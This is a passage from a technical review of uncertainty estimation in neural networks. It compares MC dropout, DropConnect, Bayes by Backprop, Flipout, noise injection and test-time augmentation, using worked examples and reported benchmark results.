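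This mattered in a task that uses uncertainty to choose which examples to label next. The experiment started with five labelled examples from a dataset of 11,934 naval propulsion readings and added the example with the highest variance 50 times. With one hidden layer, selection by dropout variance ended with a test error of 0.69, far worse than the 0.22 from random selection. With exact inference, selection by variance gave an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 for random selection. With three hidden layers, dropout did slightly better than random selection (0.38 against 0.43), so the problem was milder in the deeper network here.

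These are regression problems with few input variables, and Foong and colleagues agree that the finding matters most for such problems. A photograph has thousands of pixels, and a new one rarely lies on a straight line between two training images. Smith and Gal's overlaid digits do lie on such lines, and the mutual information from dropout peaked between the two originals, so the failure isn't universal in deep image classifiers. But they tested this on one handwriting dataset and didn't compare dropout with an exact posterior. The warning is still a serious one for a user whose inputs are a dozen sensor readings.

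### What is left without the Bayesian reading

Even if the dropout masks do not sample from a posterior, the passes still show how much a prediction depends on which units are present, in a network trained with units missing. A prediction is plausibly more reliable when many thinned networks agree on it than when they disagree. This argument needs no prior, but it shows only that the method is plausible, so the method has to be tested before it is trusted.

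MC dropout has done well in some tests. Gal and Ghahramani compared it with two methods designed for approximate Bayesian inference on ten regression datasets, and it had the highest log-likelihood on all ten. Foong and colleagues accept that Bayesian neural networks have given useful uncertainty estimates, but consider it an open question how much this is due to any resemblance between the approximate and exact posteriors.

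Treating dropout as a heuristic changes what a user can claim, because the size of the spread depends on the chosen dropout rate. Gal and Ghahramani state in their appendix that the dropout model is not calibrated and that its uncertainty can grow with the magnitude of the data. For regression, they suggest comparing the uncertainty of each new input with that of the training set. A standard deviation of 5 indicates serious doubt if nearly all training examples have standard deviations between 0.2 and 2, but relative confidence if most have values between 10 and 15. A classifier's mutual information can likewise be expressed as a percentile, preferably relative to held-out examples, because a network is often too sure of the examples it trained on. Changing the trained network or the dropout rate requires computing the percentiles again.

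## Perturbing the weights instead of the units

When dropout removes a unit, it also removes every weight leaving that unit. DropConnect removes individual weights, so a unit can lose its connection to one unit in the next layer and keep its connection to another. As with dropout, one can keep removing weights at random at test time, run the network many times and average the class probabilities.

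McClure and Kriegeskorte (2016), in *Robustly representing uncertainty through sampling in deep neural networks*, write both methods as one formula. On each pass, the network uses the weights

W = M ∘ Z

where M holds the learned weights, Z is a random mask of the same size, and ∘ multiplies the two entry by entry. Each row of M here holds the weights leaving one unit (the formula for dropout in the previous section put them in a column). Dropout draws one random number per row of Z and repeats it along the row. Dropconnect draws a new number for every entry.

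### Bernoulli and Gaussian masks

The random numbers can come from different distributions. A Bernoulli mask keeps an entry with probability p and sets it to zero otherwise. After the usual rescaling, the kept entries equal 1/p, so the mask has a mean of 1 and a variance of (1 − p)/p. A Gaussian mask draws from a normal distribution with the same mean and variance, which means a standard deviation of

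√((1 − p)/p)

The standard deviation is 1 when p is 0.5 and 0.33 when p is 0.9. Readers should check whether p is the probability of keeping or of dropping, because McClure and Kriegeskorte use it for dropping, which gives the reciprocal. At p = 0.8, the standard deviation is 0.5 under the first convention and 2 under the second.

A Gaussian mask makes weights larger or smaller but almost never removes one completely. It also reverses the sign of some weights, about 16% of them when the standard deviation is 1.

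Suppose two units each output 1 and feed two units in the next layer. The weights leaving the first unit are 2 and −1, and those leaving the second are 1 and 3. Without noise, the next layer receives totals of 3 and 2. The table shows one possible draw of each mask at p = 0.5.

| Method | Mask, row by row | Weights used, row by row | Totals received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernoulli dropout | (2, 2), (0, 0) | (4, −2), (0, 0) | 4 and −2 |
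| Bernoulli dropconnect | (2, 0), (0, 2) | (4, 0), (0, 6) | 4 and 6 |
| Gaussian dropout | (1.5, 1.5), (0.2, 0.2) | (3, −1.5), (0.2, 0.6) | 3.2 and −0.9 |
| Gaussian dropconnect | (1.5, 0.2), (−0.3, 1.1) | (3, −0.2), (−0.3, 3.3) | 2.7 and 3.1 |

With either method, the first total has a variance of 5 over many draws and the second a variance of 10. Under dropout the totals move together because both depend on the same two random numbers, whereas under dropconnect they vary independently.

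This matters most in the last layer. Suppose a unit there adds 5 to the logits of both classes. Dropping the unit lowers both logits equally, and since the softmax depends only on their difference, the probabilities don't change. Dropconnect can cut one of the two weights and double the other, which changes the difference by 10. Passes through the same trained network can therefore disagree a lot under dropconnect even if they agree exactly under dropout.

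### The Bayesian reading of a Gaussian mask

The argument for treating dropout masks as samples from an approximate posterior also applies to dropconnect. With Gaussian masks, however, each weight has a normal distribution whose standard deviation is proportional to the weight's learned value. The KL divergence from the prior depends on that standard deviation, so weight decay accounts for only part of it. McClure and Kriegeskorte drop the remaining part, which is never negative, and minimise what is left.

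That gives a weaker guarantee than it may seem, because they minimise a lower bound on the loss, and the loss itself can be much higher. The part they drop is largest for weights near zero. Such a weight has almost no spread, while the prior is wide, so the divergence between the weight's distribution and the prior grows without limit as the weight approaches zero.

Another limitation of a fixed mask, which doesn't depend on the derivation, is that the training data affect the noise on a weight only through the weight's size. At p = 0.5, a weight of 2 gets twice as much noise as a weight of 1, even if the data determine the larger weight very precisely.

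### Learning the noise on each weight

*Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues, 2015) introduces Bayes by Backprop, a method that learns the amount of noise for each weight during training. It stores two numbers per weight, a mean μ and a parameter ρ. The standard deviation of the noise is σ = log(1 + exp(ρ)), which is always positive.

1. Draw a random number ε for every weight from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
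2. Set each weight to μ + σε.
3. Compute the loss log Q(W) − log P(W) − log P(data | W), where Q is the learned distribution over the weights and P(W) is the prior.
4. Adjust μ and ρ by gradient descent.

On average, the first two terms of the loss equal the KL divergence from the prior, which discourages the spread from collapsing to zero. The last term penalises noise that harms the predictions. A weight that the data determine precisely should therefore end up with a small σ, while one that hardly affects the predictions can stay close to the prior. More training examples give the last term more influence, so the spread can shrink, which dropout at a fixed rate cannot guarantee.

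The method doubles the number of parameters, so Blundell and colleagues' largest digit classifier, with 2.4 million weights, had about 4.8 million parameters to learn. They found that each training iteration took about twice as long as with dropout.

The results of Bayes by Backprop on MNIST depended heavily on the prior. With two hidden layers of 1,200 units, plain training gave a test error of 1.88% and dropout gave 1.36%. Bayes by Backprop with a normal prior did worse than either, at 2.04%. With a prior that mixes a wide normal distribution and a very narrow one, the error was 1.32%. The better prior has three settings (the two widths and the proportions of the mixture), which were chosen using held-out digits. Anyone who uses the method has to do that search as well as train the extra parameters.

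These error rates don't show whether the classifier was more uncertain when it was more likely to be wrong. For evidence about uncertainty, Blundell and colleagues fitted a curve to noisy points. Their network's range of predictions widened where there were no data, while an ordinary network gave a single curve.

The learned noise also seems to indicate which weights matter. "Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks" ranked the weights of a trained network by |μ|/σ and set the lowest-ranked ones to zero. Removing 95% of them raised the error only from 1.24% to 1.29%, and removing 98% raised it to 1.39%. The final network can therefore be much smaller than the one needed for training, but showing that σ helps choose which weights to remove would require a comparison with pruning by |μ| alone.

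It is less clear whether learned weight noise gives better uncertainty estimates than dropout. *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation* (Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik, 2025) compared MC dropout with Gaussian processes and Bayesian neural networks. The Bayesian models became more uncertain between and beyond the training points, and MC dropout largely did not, though the paper limits this conclusion to the implementations it tested. Foong and colleagues found that giving each weight its own normal distribution, as Bayes by Backprop does, also produced far too little uncertainty between clusters of data. "Bayesian neural network" covers many approximations, so a good result for one doesn't show that the others work well.

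### The cost of drawing noise for every example

Weight noise is also awkward to train with. A layer of 1,000 units feeding another 1,000 has a million weights. For a batch of 128 examples, dropout needs 128,000 random numbers in that layer, and separate weight noise for each example needs 128 million. Programs therefore usually draw the weight noise once and share it across the batch.

Wen, Vicol and colleagues (2018), in *Flipout*, explain why sharing the same noise across a batch slows training. A larger batch normally gives a more precise gradient because the examples' random errors partly cancel. When all the examples share the same noise, part of their error is the same, and averaging cannot remove that part. In the paper's measurements, the variance of the gradient stopped falling at a batch size somewhere between 100 and 1,000.

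Flipout draws one noise matrix per batch and changes the signs of its entries differently for each example:

ΔWₙ = ΔW ∘ (rₙ sₙᵀ)

Here ΔW is the shared noise, and rₙ and sₙ are the nth example's lists of random signs, each +1 or −1. In the layer described above, each example needs only 2,000 signs instead of a million random numbers. The noise is still not fully independent across examples, but the gradient variance fell as if it were in every network that Wen and colleagues tested.

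Flipout requires independent noise on each weight, with positive and negative values of the same size equally likely. Normal noise meets this condition. Dropconnect meets it only at p = 0.5, where the rescaled mask is 0 or 2, so the noise around its mean of 1 is −1 or +1. At p = 0.8, the mask is 0 or 1.25, so the noise is −1 or +0.25, and flipping its sign would change the distribution.

A training update with flipout takes about twice as much computation as one with shared noise, because it multiplies two matrices instead of one. When Wen and colleagues trained digit classifiers with Bayes by Backprop in batches of 8,192, flipout needed about a third as many iterations, so training was about 1.5 times as fast. With small batches, the shared error matters less, and the extra computation may not be worthwhile.

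Sharing noise is less of a problem at test time. If a program runs 100 passes and uses one weight draw for all test images on each pass, each image's prediction is still averaged over 100 draws. But the images also share the remaining error, so an unlucky set of draws can shift the confidence on many of them in the same direction. Repeating the procedure with new draws shows how much this affects a metric such as the ECE.

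### Units against weights on noisy images

McClure and Kriegeskorte compared Bernoulli and Gaussian noise on units and on weights in convolutional networks. Their networks had two convolutional layers for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. They averaged 10 passes per image and repeated the test on images with added Gaussian noise, with a standard deviation of up to 5 for the MNIST digits and up to 1 for the photographs.

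They also tested a combination of Bernoulli dropout and Gaussian dropconnect, which they call spike-and-slab dropout. It sets some rows of the weight matrix to zero and adds independent noise to the weights in the remaining rows. The table gives the error rates on clean test images.

| Training noise | MNIST, one pass | MNIST, 10 passes | CIFAR-10, one pass | CIFAR-10, 10 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
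| None | 0.76% | – | 25.86% | – |
| Bernoulli dropconnect | 0.56% | 0.56% | 16.46% | 16.59% |
| Gaussian dropconnect | 0.56% | 0.58% | 16.78% | 16.65% |
| Bernoulli dropout | 0.49% | 0.48% | 11.23% | 9.95% |
| Gaussian dropout | 0.42% | 0.36% | 9.07% | 9.00% |
| Spike-and-slab dropout | 0.48% | 0.46% | 10.64% | 10.05% |

Every kind of training noise lowered the error on clean images. With one pass, Gaussian dropout cut the MNIST error from 0.76% to 0.42%, or 34 fewer mistakes on 10,000 test digits. Adding noise to units clearly improved accuracy on clean images more than adding noise to weights, especially on the photographs. But as McClure and Kriegeskorte added more noise to the test images, the dropout networks fell further behind the dropconnect networks. They conclude that sampling weights represents uncertainty more robustly than sampling units, whether the mask is Bernoulli or Gaussian.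 Gaussian dropout had the lowest error on clean images but was less robust to noise than Bernoulli dropout.

As the image noise increased, averaging over passes consistently gave better calibration than a single pass. McClure and Kriegeskorte measured calibration by the mean squared gap between the predicted probability of a label and how often that label was correct. Averaging likely helped because accuracy falls as the images get noisier, and averaging passes that disagree lowers confidence too.

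Part of dropconnect's advantage may come from noise on the weights that connect the pixels to the first layer. The dropconnect networks had noise on all their weights, whereas the dropout networks had noise only after the first layer. Training with noisy first-layer weights may prepare a network for noisy pixels in particular, because both disturb what the first layer computes. If so, the advantage might not extend to blur or unfamiliar objects, which this experiment didn't cover. Dropconnect also had a much higher error on clean photographs, about 16.6% against 10% for Bernoulli dropout.

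Repeated passes consistently improved accuracy only for Bernoulli and spike-and-slab dropout, and the largest gain in the table is for Bernoulli dropout on CIFAR-10. McClure and Kriegeskorte found that on CIFAR-10, one pass and many passes were about equally accurate at low drop rates, but the average of many passes was more accurate at high rates. This may explain why Gal and Ghahramani found single-pass dropout inaccurate when every layer used it, while Srivastava and colleagues found that dropout in every layer helped. It also means that the exact rate matters less when passes are averaged.

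Spike-and-slab dropout was a reasonable compromise because it was about as accurate as Bernoulli dropout on clean images and represented its uncertainty more robustly under noise, without any extra parameters. But the amounts of noise are still fixed before training. *Knowing what you know in brain segmentation using Bayesian deep neural networks* (2018) criticises this and proposes a version that learns a dropout rate for each filter and a separate spread for each weight, which brings back the extra parameters of Bayes by Backprop.

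### Monte Carlo noise injection

A more recent method adds noise to the weights instead of multiplying them by a mask. Yuan, Li and Kuruoglu (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification With Noise Injection in Neural Networks*, call it Monte Carlo noise injection, or MCNI. In training and at test time, each weight w becomes

w + αε

where ε comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and the same variance as the weights in that layer. The coefficient α sets the noise level. It is fixed in one version of the method and learned for each weight in the other. The test procedure is the same as for MC dropout.

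Yuan and colleagues argue that training with this noise and weight decay is equivalent to Bayesian inference on a deep Gaussian process, much as Gal and Ghahramani argued for dropout. The loss in their derivation contains the prediction error and the weight decay, but no term for the size of the noise. That is reasonable if the size is fixed in advance, but when training can change α, the divergence from the prior also depends on α, and the loss then lacks the term that keeps the noise from vanishing. They recognise this risk and suggest adding a reward for larger α where needed. The user sets the strength of that reward, so the learned spread depends on this setting as well as on the data.

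Their classification test used CIFAR-10 and a small network, ResNet8, with a dropout rate of 0.3 for MC dropout and α = 0.02 for fixed MCNI. They repeated the test five times and reported means and standard deviations.

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network without noise | 72.05% ± 0.29 | 0.0198 ± 0.003 | 0.3874 ± 0.003 |
| MC dropout | 70.79% ± 0.71 | 0.0187 ± 0.004 | 0.3885 ± 0.010 |
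| MCNI, fixed α | 71.08% ± 0.79 | 0.0192 ± 0.005 | 0.3854 ± 0.010 |
| MCNI, learned α | 71.19% ± 0.80 | 0.0143 ± 0.005 | 0.3833 ± 0.011 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that MCNI is better calibrated than the alternatives, but their results give little support for ranking the methods. The fixed version of MCNI had a slightly higher ECE than MC dropout, and the learned version had the lowest ECE, by about one standard deviation. All three noisy methods were slightly less accurate than the ordinary network, which was already well calibrated.

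The fixed noise was also very small. With α = 0.02, its standard deviation is 2% of the typical size of a weight. Bernoulli dropconnect would add a similar amount of noise if it dropped about one weight in 2,500. Noise this small is unlikely to change the confidence on ordinary photographs much.

The results on eight regression datasets favour MCNI more strongly, but they are weak evidence that weight noise is better than well-tuned dropout. One of the two versions of MCNI had the lowest error on every dataset, though often by less than the standard deviation. On six of them, both versions also had a lower log loss (the negative log-likelihood) than MC dropout, and on the protein data the learned version's was lower by 952. If that is an average per test example, MC dropout's typical errors there were more than 40 times the standard deviation it predicted, and a baseline with so little predicted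 spread is easy to beat on log loss. The spread was probably so small because the predicted variance came only from differences between passes and included nothing for noise in the targets, while the search for settings allowed dropout rates as low as 0.001.

Yuan and colleagues also added increasing amounts of noise to one picture of a ship. The ordinary network began to classify it as a truck when the noise reached a standard deviation of 0.06. MC dropout and fixed MCNI did so at 0.07, and learned MCNI at 0.10. The outputs of the noisy methods also became more scattered as the noise grew. One picture isn't enough to establish which method is better.

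Classifying the CIFAR-10 test set took 0.98 seconds with the ordinary network, 4.58 seconds with 100 passes of MC dropout and 4.92 seconds with 100 passes of fixed MCNI, so weight noise was only slightly slower than dropout at test time. A hundred passes took only about five times as long as one, probably because loading data and other fixed overheads account for most of the running time with such a small network.

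### Larger networks

Most of the evidence on weight noise comes from images of digits, small photographs and tables of a few thousand rows. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026), in *probly*, ran a larger comparison using a ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. The comparison included MC dropout, dropconnect and Bayesian networks with learned weight distributions.

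A single ordinary network was highly competitive at rejecting the images most likely to be misclassified. Where another method beat it, Hofman and colleagues attribute this more to how that method builds its set of networks than to how it represents uncertainty. The single network did clearly worse at recognising pictures of textures and wildlife as unfamiliar. Deep ensembles were among the methods that outperformed it there, but they took about 25 hours to train, compared with 3 hours for a single network. If the only goal is to reject doubtful images, the plain softmax confidence is therefore worth checking before adding any kind of noise.

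Restricting the learned noise to the last layer avoids most of its overhead. Hofman and colleagues tested one such method, the variational Bayesian last layer, which keeps ordinary weights everywhere else. Sampling takes little computation for the same reason as with dropout in the last layer only. On CIFAR-10, in a task where uncertainty determines which images to label next, the method used a single network and came close to the ensembles. Most of the ensembles' lead in that task came from better predictions, since they did well even when the next images were picked at random. The last-layer method's result may likewise reflect accuracy more than a good measure of uncertainty.

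## Perturbing the input, and what it measures that dropout does not

Input noise changes the example and keeps the network fixed, whereas dropout and weight noise change the network from one pass to the next. *Uncertainty as a Proxy for Semantic Correctness in Diffusion-Based Medical Image Synthesis* (2026) makes the same distinction between test-time augmentation, which keeps the weights fixed and tests the model's sensitivity to its input, and MC dropout, which changes the network's structure on every pass.

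The input-noise method runs the network in evaluation mode with dropout off, so that only the noise varies. On each of the T passes, it adds a separate random number to every input feature, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The averaging and the scores are the same as for dropout.

The strength of the noise depends on the pixel scale as well as on σ. On pixels scaled from 0 to 1, σ = 0.1 is about 25 of the 255 grey levels. Many programs then standardise the pixels, for example by dividing them by 0.25, and if the noise is added after that, σ = 0.1 is only about 6 grey levels. Clipping the noisy pixels back to the valid range also weakens the noise in very dark and very bright areas.

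### The spread of a score is a gradient

Write s(x) for a score that the network computes from an input x, such as the gap between the logits of two classes. For small noise ξ, a first-order Taylor expansion gives

s(x + ξ) ≈ s(x) + Σᵢ ξᵢ ∂s/∂xᵢ

The first term is the same on every pass and adds no variance. The noise on each feature is independent with variance σ², so the variances of the other terms add up:

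Var[s] ≈ σ² Σᵢ (∂s/∂xᵢ)² = σ² ‖∇s(x)‖²

The standard deviation of the score is therefore σ times the length of its input gradient. If the gradient has length 10 and σ is 0.05, the logit gap varies by about 0.5 between passes. This standard deviation measures local sensitivity, which is how much the score changes when the input changes slightly. The formula contains no term for how many training examples lay near x or how well they determined the weights.

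For a classifier with a linear boundary, the distance from the input to the boundary is the gap between the two class scores divided by the length of the gap's gradient. The share of noisy passes that predict the other class depends only on this distance in units of σ. It is about 16% at a distance of one σ and 2.3% at two. A deep network's boundary is curved, so these shares are only a rough guide.

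With two classes, the gradient of the probability p is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the logit gap, so the same small variation in the gap changes p about 13 times as much at 0.5 as at 0.98. *Dynamic Probabilistic Noise Injection for Membership Inference Defense* (2025) uses the same first-order approximation but associates confident predictions with sharper, more brittle boundaries. Both can be true, because a confident prediction's logit gap can change steeply with the input while the softmax turns that change into a small change in probability. A measure of sensitivity among confident predictions should therefore include the spread of the logits as well as that of the probabilities.

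With very small noise, sampling is a slow way to measure a gradient. Automatic differentiation computes the gradient of a score in one backward pass, whereas a standard deviation estimated from 20 noisy passes has an error of about 16%. Sampling is useful when the user can't compute gradients, as with a model behind a web service, or when the noise is too large for the first-order formula. For example, if a ReLU unit switches on only when a feature rises by 0.1, its gradient at the current input is zero, so the formula predicts no spread. But with σ = 0.2, the unit switches on in about 31% of passes.

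### Choosing the noise level

The right σ depends on what the passes are for.

To probe sensitivity, one wants noise that keeps the input recognisable and leaves accuracy nearly intact. Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, call such a disturbance tolerable. They use it to bound the chance that a noisy output Z misses the true value Y by at least t:

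P(|Z − Y| ≥ t) ≤ Var[Z] / (t − C)², for t > C

where C is the error of the average output. The bound supports reading the variance as uncertainty only while C is small, and strong noise makes C larger. But C is also unknown for a new input, and it is large when the network is consistently wrong, which is when a warning is most needed. The bound is better as an argument against excessive noise than as a guarantee about one prediction.

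One can try several noise levels on held-out data, discard those that clearly reduce accuracy, and keep the one whose spread in predictions best predicts errors. Mi and colleagues tried six values from 0.01 to 0.5. The held-out examples should include the kinds of error that matter, because a level that helps detect blurry photographs may not help detect unusual objects.

When the passes represent measurement error, σ is a property of the instrument, and one can estimate it by measuring the same object repeatedly. If σ were tuned to improve a score instead, the passes would no longer represent that error.

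Test-time augmentation averages predictions over altered copies of an input, usually to improve the prediction. The alterations must leave the label unchanged, and the network must still be able to recognise the result. Possible alterations include Gaussian noise, flips, crops and changes of brightness. Randomized smoothing is a separate technique that uses noisy copies to prove that small changes can't alter the predicted class, and it has its own rules for choosing σ.

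Equal noise on every pixel also produces images unlike anything a camera records. Jelea, Belbachir and Leordeanu (2025), in *Learning from Random Subspace Exploration*, add the noise in a different coordinate system. They use principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. They express each input in those directions, add noise there, and convert the result back into an ordinary input. For a direction i, the standard deviation of the noise is

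σᵢ = σ δᵢ / vᵢ

where δᵢ is the range of the data in that direction and vᵢ is its share of the total variance. In one version of the method the level is the same for every copy, and in another it rises from copy to copy, starting at zero.

Jelea and colleagues expect the noisy copies to be natural variations of the input, but the formula makes this less likely. The range of the data usually grows with the square root of the variance, so σᵢ grows as the variance shrinks, and a direction with 1% of the variance of another gets about ten times as much noise. Discarding the directions with the least variance limits the problem. On underwater videos of salmon, where the network marked which pixels belonged to fish, the spread across copies tracked the error at every noise level they plotted. That supports using the spread to rank pixels, but it doesn't test whether an image classifier's confidence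 is right.

### Training with noise changes the answer

Noise during training reduces the same gradients that noise at test time measures. Bishop (1995), in *Training with Noise is Equivalent to Tikhonov Regularization*, showed this for small noise. Suppose training minimises the squared error between outputs yₖ and targets, and adds fresh noise of variance η² to the inputs each time. Expanding the outputs as above and averaging over the noise gives the ordinary error plus η² times a penalty. The terms that are linear in the noise average to zero. One remaining term multiplies the network's curvature by its errors, and Bishop shows that this term vanishes to the order of the approximation when the network reaches its minimum. The penalty that is left is

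½ Σₖ Σᵢ (∂yₖ/∂xᵢ)²

averaged over the training inputs. *Staying on the Manifold* (2025) reaches the same penalty by assuming that the network fits its training points, and concludes that noise makes the function flat around them.

A network trained with noise will therefore usually show less spread near its training data than one trained without it. The smaller spread shows that its outputs are less sensitive to input noise, but not that its predictions are more often right or that it is more certain about the facts. A spread threshold set for one network also won't work for the other.

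Classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy instead of squared error, which changes the penalty. Bishop finds that each squared slope is then divided by yₖ(1 − yₖ). For a two-class network with one output y and logit z, this works out as

½ y(1 − y) Σᵢ (∂z/∂xᵢ)²

The factor y(1 − y) is 0.25 when y is 0.5 and 0.0099 when y is 0.99, so training noise penalizes the same logit slope about 25 times as heavily at y = 0.5 as at y = 0.99. It therefore does little to flatten the logit where the classifier is already confident.

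The penalty applies only near the training data, so noise training could in principle make the spread more useful by flattening the function around familiar inputs and leaving it steep around unfamiliar ones. Bishop's derivation does not guarantee this. A linear classifier, for example, has the same gradient everywhere, so flattening it near the data flattens it everywhere.

### One linear classifier under three disturbances

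A classifier small enough to work out by hand shows how input noise differs from dropout and weight noise. It has two classes and four inputs. Every weight is 1 and every input equals c. The logit gap is the sum of the inputs, 4c, and the softmax turns this gap into the probability of class 1.

- Dropout at rate 0.5 removes each input half the time and doubles it otherwise. Each contribution is 0 or 2c, with a mean of c and a variance of c². The gap has a mean of 4c and a standard deviation of 2c.
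- Weight noise of 0.5 gives each contribution a standard deviation of 0.5c, so the gap has a standard deviation of c.
- Input noise of 0.5 gives each contribution a standard deviation of 0.5 whatever c is, so the gap has a standard deviation of 1. The gradient formula gives the same result, σ‖∇s‖ = 0.5 × 2, and it is exact here because the gap is linear.

The table shows the average probability of class 1 over very many passes.

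| c | No disturbance | Dropout | Weight noise | Input noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.881 | 0.844 | 0.871 | 0.845 |
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.932 | 0.972 | 0.972 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.964 | 0.998 | 0.9994 |
| 10 | 1.0000 | 0.969 | 0.99996 | 1.0000 |

At c = 0.5, dropout and input noise produce the same standard deviation and nearly the same confidence, but their results diverge as c grows. Dropout removes all four inputs in one pass out of 16, which makes the gap zero and the probability 0.5 for any c. Every other pass approaches a probability of 1, so the average tends to 15/16 + 1/32 = 31/32, or about 0.969. Under weight noise, the gap is c times a normal variable with mean 4 and standard deviation 1. That variable is negative about three times in 100,000, so the average tends to 0.99997. Under input noise, the gap has a mean of 4c and a fixed standard deviation of 1, so the average tends to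 1.

At c = 0, the input lies exactly on the boundary between the classes. Dropout and weight noise only multiply zeros there, so every pass gives a probability of 0.5 and the mutual information is zero. Input noise moves the example to one side of the boundary or the other, which gives a mutual information of about 0.094 nats. As c grows, dropout's mutual information tends to 0.096 nats and that of input noise tends to zero.

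This contrast depends partly on where zero is on the input scale. Suppose someone adds 10 to every input and subtracts 40 from the logit gap to compensate. The classifier gives the same answers, and input noise still gives a standard deviation of 1. But at the old c = 1, every input is now 11, so dropout's standard deviation rises from 2 to 22. Input noise depends only on the function that the network computes, whereas dropout also depends on how the network computes it. Input noise therefore can't show whether other weights would have fitted the training data equally well.

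### Inputs far from the training data

A ReLU network behaves like this linear classifier far enough along a straight line from the origin, because the logit gap usually keeps growing there while its gradient stays constant. Input noise then varies the gap by a fixed amount, so softmax confidence approaches 1 with or without noise. Averaging over noisy inputs therefore doesn't prevent overconfidence far from the data.

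Dropout and weight noise do limit the confidence, because the variation they cause grows in proportion to the gap. But the limit can be high, and it doesn't keep falling as the input moves away. In the example, average confidence under dropout rises from 0.844 to 0.969 and is the same whether c is 10 or 1,000. With 100 equal inputs instead of four, dropout would almost never remove them all, and the limit would be almost exactly 1. With two units that contribute +4 and −2, as in the earlier dropout example, one mask in four reverses the class and another removes both units, so the limit is 0.625. How much dropout lowers confidence for distant inputs therefore depends on how often removing units reverses the prediction.

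Photographs can't move arbitrarily far away, but the same weakness can appear at ordinary pixel values. If a picture of an unknown object lies well inside the region the network assigns to "dog", mild noise leaves it in that region and all the passes agree. Input noise can show that an input is near a boundary or on a steep part of the function, but it shouldn't be the only check for unfamiliar inputs.

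### Passing on known measurement noise

Suppose the classifier learned from accurate measurements, but a less accurate sensor now supplies an input with a known error of standard deviation σ. If true values near the reading were about equally common beforehand, the true value is equally likely to lie above or below the reading. Averaging the classifier's predictions over copies of the reading with noise of standard deviation σ then gives the average prediction over the plausible true values. In the linear example with c = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, this lowers the confidence from 0.881 to 0.845. The drop reflects data uncertainty, because more training examples wouldn't make the sensor more accurate.

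Perturbing the input doesn't work if the training data came from the same noisy sensor. The classifier has then learned how noisy readings relate to labels, so its single-pass probability already includes the effect of the noise, and adding noise of scale σ counts that effect twice.

Another approach gives the network the noise level as an extra input and lets it learn how to use it. Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich (2025), in *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Explicitly Model Input Uncertainty?*, tested this with networks that take two inputs, the measured values and their uncertainty. Their main toy task was Two Moons, in which the network classifies points by which of two interlocking half circles they belong to. They trained at a noise setting of 0.2, then raised the setting from 0 to 2 at test time while keeping the measured values fixed.

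With dropout and dropconnect, the output uncertainty hardly changed as the stated noise rose. Confidence fell clearly for an ensemble of five networks and for a network with learned weight noise trained with flipout. The same pattern appeared on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small grey pictures of clothing, with training at a noise level of 0.1 and testing at levels up to 0.3. The calibration results were inconclusive.

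These results show that dropout doesn't automatically turn a larger stated input error into a less confident prediction. They are weaker evidence about which method models input noise best. The measured values stayed clean while the second input changed. During training, that input never indicated that a label was less reliable, so the networks had no reason to learn that a larger value should lower their confidence. The ensemble may have reacted because its members disagreed about unfamiliar values of the second input, which would be model uncertainty.

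This interpretation also fits an experiment by Valdenegro-Toro and Zullich, who trained with five different noise settings and found that the confidence of most methods barely varied with the setting. A network can reasonably ignore an input that doesn't help to predict the label, but they warn that such a network will also stay confident about abnormally noisy readings. Their regression test is harder to use, because in the text they describe the flipout network as responding to the stated noise, while in a caption they describe it as barely sensitive.

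Running a network on noisy copies of the input avoids this problem, because the user adds the noise directly and the network doesn't have to learn what the noise level means. This takes T forward passes instead of one, and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the assumed noise distribution matches the real noise. For example, a sensor that occasionally fails completely needs a different distribution from one that always has a small error.

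### When augmentation helps to find errors

Test-time augmentation replaces small random noise with changes that a person would consider irrelevant to the label. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) compared it with MC dropout, using a network that marked blood-vessel pixels in photographs of the retina. The network processed the original image, two flips and three rotations by multiples of 90 degrees. The program reversed each flip or rotation on the output before comparing the pixels. None of these changes requires blurring or interpolation.

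The variance over these six copies identified wrong pixels better than the mutual information over 30 dropout passes. The area under the ROC curve was 0.881 for augmentation and 0.722 for dropout, and augmentation was 3.1 times as fast. The network's segmentations were worse on photographs from two other collections, but augmentation's area under the curve stayed above 0.83. Maganti attributes augmentation's advantage to the network's predictions for thin vessels and edges, which change with orientation even when dropout shows only moderate uncertainty there.

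This comparison favours augmentation only for a particular setup. The network used dropout in one place near the end, so most of the computation was identical on every pass, and the two methods used different scores. Pixels are also an easier case than whole images in one respect, because many of the errors lie along visible edges, where a small change in the output is enough to reverse the label.

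### When augmentation damages the prediction

Averaging predictions over altered copies can also make a classifier much worse. In *I Can't Believe TTA Is Not Better*, Medeiros (2026) trained four kinds of classifier on each of three sets of medical images, all shrunk to 28 × 28 pixels. The altered copies combined flips, rotations of up to 15 degrees, crops, changes in brightness and contrast, and blur. The table compares accuracy from one pass on the original image with accuracy from averaging predictions over 50 altered copies.

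| Classifier | Bowel tissue | Skin lesions | Blood cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 51.3% → 46.0% | 67.3% → 66.9% | 74.7% → 67.1% |
| Two-layer network | 50.4% → 49.9% | 68.4% → 68.4% | 79.5% → 70.7% |
| Small convolutional network | 88.1% → 59.6% | 75.7% → 73.2% | 94.5% → 79.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.0% → 55.4% | 74.2% → 75.8% | 95.7% → 85.7% |

Accuracy fell in 11 of the 12 cases, by as much as 31.6 percentage points for ResNet-18 on bowel tissue. Three of these losses were smaller than one point and could easily be chance. The single gain, of 1.6 points on about 2,000 skin images, isn't much more reliable. The large losses on tissue and blood cells are far too big to dismiss as chance.

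Medeiros attributes the damage mainly to batch normalisation. The networks were trained only on unaltered images, so the averages saved in those layers don't match the altered copies. That can't be the whole explanation, because logistic regression and the two-layer network have no batch normalisation and still lost 7.7 and 8.8 points on blood cells. Re-estimating the saved averages on altered images also gives mixed evidence. For ResNet-18 with 10 copies of the blood cells, it reduced the loss from 9.2 points to 1.3 (the original image was also in the average), but on bowel tissue it made the result worse.

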